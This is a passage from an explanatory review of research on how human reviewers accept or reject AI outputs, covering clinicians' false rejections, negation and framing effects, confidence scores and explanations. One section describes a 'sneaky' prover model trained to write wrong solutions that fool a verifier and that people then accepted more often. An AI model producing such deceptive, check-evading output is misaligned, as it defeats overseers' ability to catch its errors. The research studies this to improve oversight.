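The average also combines very different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. By the formula, the AI should have been right in about 87% of disagreements, so overruling it was rarely justified. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. By the formula, the AI should have been right in only 42% of those disagreements, so readers were sensible to usually keep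 their own answer.

### Rates among clinicians

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 2025) studied 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can become cancerous. In nearly 16% of all decisions, the AI's indication was correct and the doctor's final diagnosis was wrong. Among the 880 correct indications, the false-rejection rate was 19%.

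We can also check the formula against the paper's counts. The AI was right in 85% of the 1,034 decisions, and the doctors were right in 69% before seeing its output. If their errors were unrelated, the AI should have been right in 72% of disagreements. It was right in 77% (240 of 310), which is higher, as we would expect if they shared some errors. The doctors switched to the correct diagnosis in 86 of those 240 cases.

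Roser and colleagues estimate that doctors would have been right in about 16% more cases if they had blindly trusted the AI. That figure leaves out the 55 decisions in which the doctors ended up right although the AI was wrong. Subtracting these leaves a net gain of 110 decisions, or about 11 percentage points, which is still large.

Few of these rejections seem to have been broken-leg cases. In interviews afterwards, the doctors often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right". The paper attributes the rejections to algorithm aversion, but showing this would require a comparison with how doctors respond to human advice, which the paper lacks. The AI's display may have contributed. It marked suspicious tissue with a coloured overlay that sometimes flickered, and the overlay was steady in 82% of the successful corrections.

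*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found that dermatologists were even harder to persuade. The 223 participants classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 10% of cases. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they adopted its answer slightly more often, in 14% of cases, although the paper's broader measure of reliance was a little higher for correct advice. AI support raised their accuracy by about one percentage point. More experienced doctors relied on the AI less.

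Doctors sometimes resist less than this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology written questions and a language model that cited medical sources for its answers. Physicians who had answered wrongly switched to the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and those who had answered correctly kept their answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The citations, the written questions or the newer technology may explain the difference from the image studies, but no single experiment compared these factors.

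The table compares these results. A disagreement here is a case in which only one of the two answers, the person's first answer or the AI's, was right. The first and last columns were calculated from the published counts or, for Berger and colleagues, from rounded percentages.

| Study | Disagreements in which the AI was right | Correct AI answers adopted | Own right answers kept | Disagreements resolved correctly |
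|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | 62% | 34% | 80% | 52% |
| Roser and colleagues | 77% | 36% | 71% | 44% |
| Küper and colleagues | 71% | 10% | 86% | 32% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 78% | 64% | 65% | 64% |

Always deferring to the AI would have correctly resolved the share of disagreements in the first column, which is more than the participants resolved correctly in every row. This reflects the participants' judgment, but also the experiments' design, since most used AI systems that were more accurate than the participants.

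The rates look less alarming as a share of all correct outputs. The physicians with the citing model wrongly rejected 10% of correct outputs, about half the rate for the endoscopists or for the people in the pooled datasets.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) directly measured how often clinicians rejected correct AI recommendations. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected diagnoses and recommendations for fictional patients without first giving their own answer. They rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, a criterion of +0.49, which shows a clear lean towards acceptance. The true false-rejection rate could be as low as 9%, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Participants may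 have been more accepting because they had no first answer to defend. Most were also nurses, who may have felt less able to contradict a diagnosis.

How strongly clinicians resist correct advice also varies with the task. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four studies with 330 clinicians in total. Their index of "self-anchoring bias" compares the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds of switching to the right one. A score above 1 means rejection is more common than adoption. The index was 0.20 for spinal X-rays, 0.96 for heart tracings, 1.90 for endoscopy videos and 6.94 for MRI scans of the knee. The X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so its low score may be unreliable.

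Although the MRI result looks the worst, the radiologists lost very little accuracy by rejecting nearly all of the AI's contradictory advice instead of accepting all of it. The simulated AI in that study was 80% accurate and the 12 radiologists were 79% accurate on their own, so by the formula, the AI would be right in just over half of their disagreements. The radiologists would have gained from telling the good suggestions from the bad. Campagner and colleagues recommend an information campaign to make such readers more aware of what the technology can do, but a campaign that merely made them more willing to switch would not have taught them to tell which suggestions were good.

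### Disagreements in AI safety work

Shi and colleagues tested people on tasks closer to overseeing AI, such as judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether an AI's message was deceptive. They collected judgements on 3,957 items from 416 online raters and formed committees of three, taking the most common answer as the committee's. The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 15.5% of items the committee was wrong and Sonnet was right, and on 12.7% the reverse was true. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, these last two figures were 14.2% and 13.2%.

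These committees did not see the models' answers, so they did not overrule anything. Replacing Sonnet's answers with those of an unaided committee would turn about 24% of the correct answers into wrong ones and correct about 37% of the errors. People would probably look less useful on ordinary work, because the researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

An almost even split overall can hide very uneven splits within it. Shi and colleagues looked through the disagreements for patterns, and several of the patterns involve things that a reviewer could see before knowing the right answer:

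| Task | What a reviewer could see | Committee right | Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge questions | Sonnet marked several answers true | 96 | 23 |
| Cultural knowledge questions | Sonnet marked exactly one answer true | 20 | 133 |
| Choosing the reply a user preferred | The two replies were nearly identical | 42 | 25 |
| Choosing the reply a user preferred | The replies differed more | 28 | 75 |
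| Robot instructions with named objects and actions | Committee refused, Sonnet accepted | 48 | 15 |
| AI reports about insider trading | Sonnet called the report deceptive, committee did not | 31 | 4 |

On the cultural questions, a reviewer who overruled Sonnet whenever it marked several answers true, and deferred when it marked only one, would have resolved 84% of these disagreements correctly. The reviewer could not have inferred this rule from Sonnet's overall accuracy. It probably works because 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true answer, which would not carry over to other work. The robot instructions offer a more general lesson. When a person sees a danger that the model missed, the danger may well be real, though about a quarter of those refusals were false rejections.

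Most of these patterns also appeared with Gemini, though its disagreements with people over safe robot instructions split almost evenly. The researchers found the patterns in results they already had, so the rules need testing on new items. The reply-preference task has a further weakness, because "correct" means matching the original user's choice and the raters did not see the whole conversation.

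A model's own inconsistency was a less dependable sign that overruling it was justified. Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times and counted it as inconsistent on a question if no more than three answers agreed. When the committee disagreed with an inconsistent Sonnet, it was right 33 times and wrong 17 times on cultural questions, but right 11 times and wrong 17 times on a set of reasoning puzzles. Overruling the AI whenever its answers were inconsistent would therefore improve results on the cultural questions but worsen them on the puzzles.

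### The same people also accept wrong answers

People who reject too many correct outputs often still miss most of the wrong ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, some raters had one of two kinds of help from a model. The first was up to three candidate answers with reasons, written by Sonnet. The second split the task into smaller questions, many of which Gemini had already answered. With the first kind, committees went wrong on about 16% of the items that Sonnet got right, compared with 24% without help, but they also corrected only 21% of Sonnet's errors, down from 37%. The second kind showed a similar pattern, with corrections of Gemini's errors falling from 36% to 22%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which hid both shifts. The comparison is observational, and some of the difference may come from who did which tasks.

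In one item, raters chose between two replies about music and hormones, one of which ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unaided raters chose that reply, as the original user had. Sonnet advised that the film question was out of place, and all three raters who read this advice chose the other reply. The screen did not show the earlier conversation, in which a film had presumably come up. As in Meehl's example, the model lacked a fact that mattered, but its confident explanation persuaded raters to reject the right answer.

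Chanda and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Physicians were more likely to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, when they thought at least one citation supported it. They adopted 77% of correct answers that contradicted their own when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without it.

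More time and effort do not necessarily solve the problem. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then read a response from an early version of GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. After the research, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones, although their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, in which people who expect an answer to be right give too much weight to evidence that supports it.

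The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants' final accuracy was about 74%. Since each question had only two choices, participants must have overruled the AI about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Ten other people who did their research without AI reached 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

Some people resist advice more than others, and this seems to apply to good and bad advice alike. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports on non-experts who judged works of art with an AI's help. On average, they switched to the AI's correct answer 31% of the time when their own was wrong, and kept their own correct answer 67% of the time when the AI's was wrong. (The paper also gives figures for dermatologists, but these nearly match those of Küper and colleagues and may come from the same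 data.) The participants who were most accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. This pattern would appear if some participants were more ready than others to reject any advice. If the resistant participants had mainly been better at spotting bad advice, they should not have done worse when the advice was good.

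## How wording, negation and format affect human reviewers

An output's wording can also affect whether reviewers reject it. Suppose an AI system summarises a blood test and writes that a patient's potassium is "not outside the normal range". A hurried doctor might take this as a warning and reject the summary, though she would have accepted "potassium is normal". The double negative is a surface feature, meaning a part of the presentation that can change without affecting what the evidence supports.

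### Telling surface from substance

A difference between two versions of an output is only superficial if a reviewer who understood both would draw the same conclusion from each. People who reject one such version more often are reacting to the presentation. If the conclusions would differ, the versions carry different evidence, and it may be right to treat them differently.

The two potassium sentences rule out exactly the same readings, so they differ only in wording. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Verifying Negative Sentences* that a negative sentence without context strongly suggests that the speaker wants to exclude a live possibility. A doctor could therefore reasonably infer an earlier suspicion from a colleague's negative wording, but she can infer nothing from the choice of words if software fills in the phrase from a template.

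"No review mentions bad service" is different because it reports an absence. Suppose one in ten reviews complains about service at restaurants where it is bad, and none do where it is good. With only three reviews, a restaurant with bad service would have no complaints about it 73% of the time (0.9³), so the lack of complaints multiplies the odds of good service by only about 1.4. With 40 reviews, it multiplies them by about 68. An overseer who doubts an AI's recommendation because it rests on three reviews without complaints is reasoning well, and rewriting the sentence as "reviewers found the service good" would make it false. But if the customer asked only for a restaurant without complaints about service, their absence is enough evidence, and rejecting the recommendation for lack of praise would be a mistake.

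"Wrong 5% of the time" and "right 95% of the time" differ only in framing if every answer is either right or wrong. But if a system sometimes declines to answer, it could be wrong 5% of the time and right only 85% of the time, with no answer for the other 10%.

The test can be hard to apply to displays. The endoscopists described earlier saw a coloured overlay that sometimes flickered. The flicker was a surface feature if it came from a slow screen, but it was evidence of uncertainty if the AI's assessment was changing between video frames.

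### Why negation misleads competent readers

In an experiment Peter Wason published in 1959, people completed affirmative sentences about simple coloured displays faster than negative ones. In 1972 Herbert Clark and William Chase published four experiments in which they timed people judging whether a sentence, such as "star isn't above plus", was true of a picture. People were fastest when the sentence was wholly positive, according to Psychology Software Tools, a company that distributes a version of the task. They also judged sentences with "above" faster than those with "below".

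MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978) repeated the task with 70 students in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*. Each student read a sentence for as long as they liked, then pressed a key. Half a second later a picture replaced the sentence, and the student answered "true" or "false" as quickly as possible without making errors. After some practice, each student did 128 trials and learned after each one whether they were right.

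Students spent an average of 1.58 seconds reading each affirmative sentence and 2.20 seconds reading each negative one. The table gives one example of each type and shows what happened once the picture appeared.

| Sentence, when the star is above the plus | Correct answer | Time to answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | True | 0.77 s | 7.0% |
| Plus is above star | False | 0.97 s | 7.9% |
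| Plus is not above star | True | 1.17 s | 13.2% |
| Star is not above plus | False | 1.20 s | 9.8% |

Adding "not" nearly doubled the error rate on true sentences but raised it much less on false ones. If answering "false" counts as a rejection, the false-rejection rate rose from 7.0% to 13.2%, while the detection rate fell from 92.1% to 90.2%. By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity fell from 2.89 to 2.41 and the criterion moved from +0.03 to −0.09. Negation mostly made people worse at telling true sentences from false ones, and slightly more inclined to reject.

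The psychologists Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just proposed an explanation in 1975, which MacLeod and colleagues tested. On their account, a reader stores "plus is not above star" as a core claim, that the plus is on top, and a separate marker for "not". The reader stores the picture as an affirmative description, that the star is on top, then compares the two piece by piece, starting with the core. At each mismatch, the reader marks the pieces as dealt with and starts the comparison again. The sentence is true if the number of mismatches is even and false if it is odd.

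A true affirmative sentence has no mismatches with the picture, while a true negative has two, because its core claim conflicts with the picture and nothing in the picture matches the "not". The two mismatches cancel out, so the correct answer is "true", but a reader who loses track after the first will answer "false". This would explain why negation produces so many false rejections in particular. In the model, a mismatched core adds one step to the comparison and a negation adds four, so a true negative takes five more steps than a true affirmative.

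The students' answering times fitted this model fairly well, at about 80 milliseconds per step, but the model wrongly predicted that they would be slower on true negatives than on false ones. MacLeod and colleagues found that most students followed the predicted pattern, but a smaller group, with much higher scores on a test of spatial ability, did not. This group probably turned the sentence into an image of the expected picture and compared the real picture with that, a strategy that Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod (1980) describe.

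A reader who works out what "not above" means before seeing the picture then has only one comparison to make. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, found that people stored a sentence as words if it appeared with the picture, and as an image if the picture came later. Wang and colleagues report that with a five-second gap before the picture, people judged negative sentences as fast as affirmative ones. Working out the meaning early helps most when the negative has a single positive equivalent. A door that is not closed must be open, but a coat that is not red could be any other colour, so the reader can't form a single image of it.

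The question that comes before a negative sentence also affects how people check it. Wang and colleagues showed people a pair of objects, such as a peeled banana and an unpeeled apple, after one of two kinds of question. In some trials, the question was "Is the apple peeled?" and the answer was "It isn't". In others, the question was "Which one isn't peeled?" and the answer was "The apple". Both answers express the same fact. After the yes-or-no question, 34 of the 57 people included in the analysis seemed to check the positive claim first and then reverse their answer. After the "which one" question, no group showed that pattern.

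Accuracy was 96% for affirmative statements and 88% for negative ones, and the type of question did not significantly change this gap. Responses to negative statements were also slower after both types of question.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Rück and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, discuss sentences about familiar facts. For example, the true sentence "Zebras are not dotted" is at least as hard to process as the false "Zebras are not stripy". People may find the false sentence easier because "zebra" and "stripy" go together, or because the true one ends in a word they could not predict. *The Processing of Negation and Polarity* (2021), an overview of the field, lists word associations, context and predictability as possible explanations and says the evidence is not conclusive.

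### From sentences to AI outputs

Negative wording plausibly makes reviewers reject more correct AI outputs, but this is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have varied negation in the evidence shown to them. The mechanism should apply to anyone who compares a sentence with a fact, including a doctor comparing a summary with a lab result.

The size of the effect is much less certain. If reviewers made errors at the same rates as the students, a reviewer of 950 correct outputs would wrongly reject 125 with negative wording and 67 with affirmative wording. The students were rushing through a dull task, though, and a reviewer with several minutes per case could work out what each negative means, as the people in Tversky's experiment apparently did. But real outputs may contain several negatives in one sentence, and the reviewer may be tired or unfamiliar with the subject.

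A simple experiment could settle this. Researchers could take a set of correct and wrong outputs and write two versions of each, one citing positive evidence and the other equivalent negative evidence. They would then randomly assign the versions to reviewers. Without the wrong outputs, researchers couldn't tell whether an increase in rejections meant that reviewers had become more suspicious or worse at spotting errors.

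### Framing, fluency and numbers

Attribute framing means describing the same property in favourable or unfavourable terms. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) told some people that minced beef was 75% lean and others that it was 25% fat. People rated the "lean" beef more highly, though the gap narrowed once they had tasted it. By analogy, reviewers should reject more outputs from an AI described as "wrong 5% of the time" than from one described as "right 95% of the time", especially if they cannot check the outputs themselves.

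It may be reasonable to respond to a frame, because speakers do not choose frames at random. In *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, McKenzie and Nelson (2003) found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started out full. Similarly, a manager who introduces a system by its error rate may be hinting that she expected better. As with the potassium sentence, the wording carries no such hint when it comes from a fixed template.

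Fluency is how easily people can read or take in a text. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to see against the background. People judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, but not the fainter ones. They had little basis for judging the statements except a feeling of familiarity, so the effect may be weaker when a reviewer has evidence to read.

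Making outputs harder to read is a poor way to make reviewers check them more carefully. Some early research suggested that people solved trick maths questions better in a hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that research with many later attempts to repeat it and found no benefit.

Number formats affect understanding more directly. Suppose a second AI system screens outputs before a person sees them. As in the reviewer example at the start, 5% of outputs are wrong, and the system flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Many people would guess that a flagged output is about 80% likely to be wrong. The answer is easier to see with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group. Of every 135 outputs the system flags, 40 are wrong, or about 30%. A reviewer who believes the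 figure is 80% will be far too ready to reject flagged outputs.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave people problems of this kind in both formats. With the standard wording, people reasoned correctly on 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, estimated lower average success rates of about 4% with percentages and 24% with frequencies. Most people still get the answer wrong even with frequencies, so a designer who knows that 40 of every 135 flagged outputs are wrong should tell the reviewer that.

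### Splitting one piece of advice into its parts

Two experiments from 2026 varied what reviewers of AI advice saw. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 car advertisements with photographs, technical details and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave advice on every car. Three independent experts had decided the correct answers.

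The model judged each car three times, using only the photographs, only the technical details, and then both. One group of participants saw only the combined ("fused") verdict. A second group also saw the separate verdict for each kind of information, or modality. The other two groups saw the same displays with written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

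| What participants saw | Correct advice overruled (F) | Wrong advice overruled (H) | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 32% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.31 | +0.31 |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 28% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 | +0.47 |
| Combined verdict, explained | 28% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 | +0.42 |
| All three verdicts, explained | 23% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 | +0.56 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show that sensitivity was very low in every group and barely changed. The criterion rose, so the fuller displays mostly made people more willing to accept whatever the AI advised. This improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups.

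Compared with the plain verdict, the fullest display prevented about 72 false rejections per 1,000 decisions and added about 20 false acceptances. It is therefore the better choice unless a false acceptance does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a false rejection. The separate verdicts alone raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points across both comparisons, which was not statistically significant. Their effects on how often people overruled correct and wrong advice were statistically significant.

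When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them to people reduced the false-rejection rate from 29% to 20%, but also reduced the detection rate from 38% to 25%. Showing them had almost no effect when they disagreed. People apparently took agreement as confirmation and did not know what to do with disagreement.

In this experiment, agreement between the verdicts gave no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. A reviewer who knew this would have reached the same decision with or without the extra verdicts. The participants did not find out whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn this. Giving weight to agreement is often sensible elsewhere, since agreement between independent sources usually makes a conclusion more likely, but here both verdicts came from the same model,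 which could have made the same mistake twice.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree. On these results, that would avoid the extra false acceptances but lose the reduction in false rejections, so reviewers would perform about as well as with the combined verdict alone. It could still help if disagreement predicted errors and reviewers were told so in the display, which the researchers propose testing.

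### Putting the evidence beside the verdict

Source documents let a reviewer check the answer itself, unlike a second verdict from the same model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict of true or false, a certainty score, and two source documents that people could open on the same screen. One group also read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a control group read a restatement of the verdict and score instead.

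Participants rejected 27% of the correct verdicts and 64% of the wrong ones. This gives a sensitivity of about 0.99, roughly three times that in the used-car experiment, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to the documents. Warren and colleagues credit access to the evidence with helping people judge the AI's output, but their experiment could not confirm this because every group had the documents.

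The 27% is better read as an upper limit on false rejections than as a false-rejection rate, because the alternative to using the AI's verdict was to "do more research". People who chose this might have thought the verdict wrong, or might only have wanted more information, and in practice a correct verdict will often survive further research. Warren and colleagues had originally asked people to judge the claims true or false, but in trials people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The new choice fixed that problem, but it doesn't separate rejection from delay.

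The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong, but they did reduce how often people opened all the documents. The control group did so 83% of the time, compared with 55% for those who read about uncertainty and 57% for those who read explanations of the verdict. People may have used the explanations as a summary, which saves time if the explanations are accurate but could mislead a reviewer otherwise.

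The placement of evidence may matter as much as its wording. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. In their own study, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Placement is a surface feature, because a document supports the same conclusion whether it is behind a link or beside the verdict, but a reviewer who never opens the document cannot benefit from it. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed, such as fact-checking being a more serious task.

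The documents did not name their sources, and some people relied on the presence of statistics instead. This is risky because anyone can invent a precise figure, though it may be easier to check than a vague claim.

One of the claims also shows how easily negatives can pile up in ordinary evidence. The claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled this false, and one document denied that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" that energy. To accept the model's verdict, a reader had to reject a negative claim partly because a document denied that someone had made it. The explanation of the model's uncertainty then listed which phrases raised or lowered its certainty that the claim was false. Some participants in that group found the explanations contradictory or confusing, though their comments were not about this claim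 in particular, and the experiment did not test a simpler wording.

### Correct solutions that are hard to follow

A reviewer may reject a correct solution because it is too hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They found that training a language model only to reach correct answers on school-level maths problems could make its solutions less legible. A reviewer who understood two solutions with the same valid argument would accept both, so a difference in their legibility is a surface feature, even though it may take work to remove.

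Their remedy was a training game with three roles. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that would fool it. The researchers repeated this over several rounds so that the verifier faced increasingly convincing wrong solutions. They reasoned that a solution clear enough for a weak model to check should also be clear enough for a person.

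As training progressed, people working under a time limit became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The first result suggests fewer false rejections, though part of the improvement could be because the helpful prover made fewer mistakes. The second means that people accepted more wrong solutions from a model trained to deceive. An organisation would deploy only the helpful prover, but would need to be sure that the model it had trained was the helpful one.

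Legibility has remained a problem as models reason at greater length. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Many produced steps that neither people nor other models could easily follow, then gave a readable final answer. A reviewer who sees only the answer can read it but cannot check how the model got there, while one who sees the steps may reject a correct answer because the reasoning looks like nonsense.

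## How stated confidence, explanations and AI labels affect human reviewers

Many AI outputs come with a confidence score, an explanation or a label showing that an AI produced them. These can be evidence about whether the output is correct, so a reviewer who takes them into account may be reasoning well.

### When to trust a confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 90% of the outputs marked 90% should be correct. If scores are calibrated, reviewers should be more willing to accept outputs with higher scores.

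Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and disagrees with an AI whose errors are unrelated to hers. If the AI's calibrated confidence is 60%, the odds that it is right are 60 × 20 to 40 × 80, or a 27% chance. If its confidence is 95%, the chance is 83%. She should overrule the AI in the first case and defer to it in the second. They are equally likely to be right when the AI's confidence is 80%, the same as her own accuracy.

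A badly calibrated confidence score can be useless to reviewers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question and got six right, but it often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Students who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, about the same as the 48.5% for students who saw only the suggested answers.

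Cohen and colleagues also used visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. A different model answered these, and it often spread its probabilities across several options. When the model was right, students who saw its probabilities failed to choose its answer 24% of the time. The researchers then applied a rule to the same responses that took the model's answer if its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's. This would have cut false rejections to 5% and raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, though slightly fewer of the model's errors would have been corrected. The result shows that students had not fully used the information in the probabilities, but the rule still needs to be tested on new people and puzzles.

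In another experiment, *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

### A confident lie detector

People in one lie-detection study seem to have done the opposite of what good calibration requires. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were truthful. Each person read ten accounts, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI. Half the participants were told the AI was 54% accurate, and the other half were told it was 89% accurate.

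The AI's verdict appeared as a score from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly truthful), in five bands of confidence from "indecisive" to "very confident". Participants gave their own rating on the same scale, and the researchers measured deviation as the participant's rating minus the AI's score. Deviations grew as the accurate AI's confidence rose, especially when its verdict was "lie", although the researchers had predicted that they would shrink.

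The table shows the average deviations for "lie" verdicts. Adding each one to the middle of the AI's band gives approximately the participants' average rating.

| AI's confidence that the account was a lie | Middle of AI's band | Deviation, 54% model | People's rating, 54% model | Deviation, 89% model | People's rating, 89% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | −5 | +5.8 | +0.8 | +7.9 | +2.9 |
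| Poorly confident | −14.5 | +15.9 | +1.4 | +11.6 | −2.9 |
| Moderately confident | −24.5 | +21.0 | −3.5 | +14.9 | −9.6 |
| Confident | −34.5 | +27.2 | −7.3 | +25.2 | −9.3 |
| Very confident | −45 | +39.5 | −5.5 | +26.4 | −18.6 |

In Loconte and colleagues' study, people's ratings generally moved towards the AI's verdict as its confidence rose, but by less than the AI's score did. From the least to the most confident band, the accurate AI's score fell by 40 points and people's ratings fell by about 21. With the inaccurate AI, people's ratings fell by only about 6. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident verdicts more, but the gap between rating and score would also widen for somebody who ignored the AI and left every rating at zero, from 5 points in the first band to 45 in the last.

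"Truthful" verdicts show the same pattern. With the accurate AI, deviations went from +8.2 to −15.1, yet people's ratings rose from about +13 to +30. With the inaccurate AI, deviations went from +6.1 to −22.6, yet ratings rose from about +11 to +22.

A participant who moves away from a verdict has therefore not necessarily rejected a correct one. Someone who changes −45 to −20 still thinks the account is a lie, and if the account was truthful, the change is an improvement. The inaccurate AI was wrong 46% of the time, so participants had little reason to follow it. Its scores, read as probabilities as the researchers intended, implied an average confidence of about 75%, which was far too high. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a "very confident" verdict from either AI was no more likely to be right than an "indecisive" one.

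People accepted the AI's "lie" verdicts less readily than its "truthful" ones. Their average rating was about +19 after "truthful" and only −5 after "lie", even though the AI's scores were equally far from zero for both verdicts.

The researchers measured final accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen truthful account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.50. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but the people it advised scored only 0.76. The inaccurate AI scored 0.54 and the people it advised scored 0.57, which was not a significant difference.

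The fall to 0.76 shows that people rejected some correct AI verdicts. If every rating had stayed on the AI's side of zero, about 79% of the pairs (0.89 × 0.89) would have remained in the right order, so the score could not have dropped below about 0.79. People must therefore have reversed some verdicts, and many of those must have been correct, because people's ratings ended up worse than the AI's. The averages do not show how many correct verdicts people reversed.

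This fits an earlier result that Loconte and colleagues describe. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) found that a lie-detection model was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

### Why people resisted the accusations

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies. Earlier research puts ordinary people at about chance, yet even participants with the 89% model rated themselves slightly above it after the task. Those who thought they were better than the AI deviated further from it, with a modest correlation of 0.34. Causation may partly run the other way, since people who had often disagreed with the AI may have concluded that it was poor.

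Other work supports the role of overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people whose self-confidence was a poorer match for their accuracy under-relied on AI advice more, with a correlation of 0.34. In a small study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students adopted a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were surest. This pattern is sensible only if the students who felt sure were more often right.

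Another possible explanation is truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, because most people usually are honest. An AI's score alone may not overcome that assumption. The assumption could be reasonable in daily life, where lies are rare, but half the accounts in this experiment were lies.

Loconte and colleagues also point to the social consequences of falsely calling somebody a liar. Their experiment provides little direct evidence for this, because participants didn't know the writers and heard nothing about what would happen to them. A fraud investigator facing a real claimant might be more reluctant to make an accusation.

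### Explanations that invite correction

An explanation can give a reviewer something to dispute. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the American company that owns the handbag brands Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's "allocators" decide how many of each product to send to each shop, and in the experiment two algorithms each advised on half the decisions. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, one was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which allocators could easily understand. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

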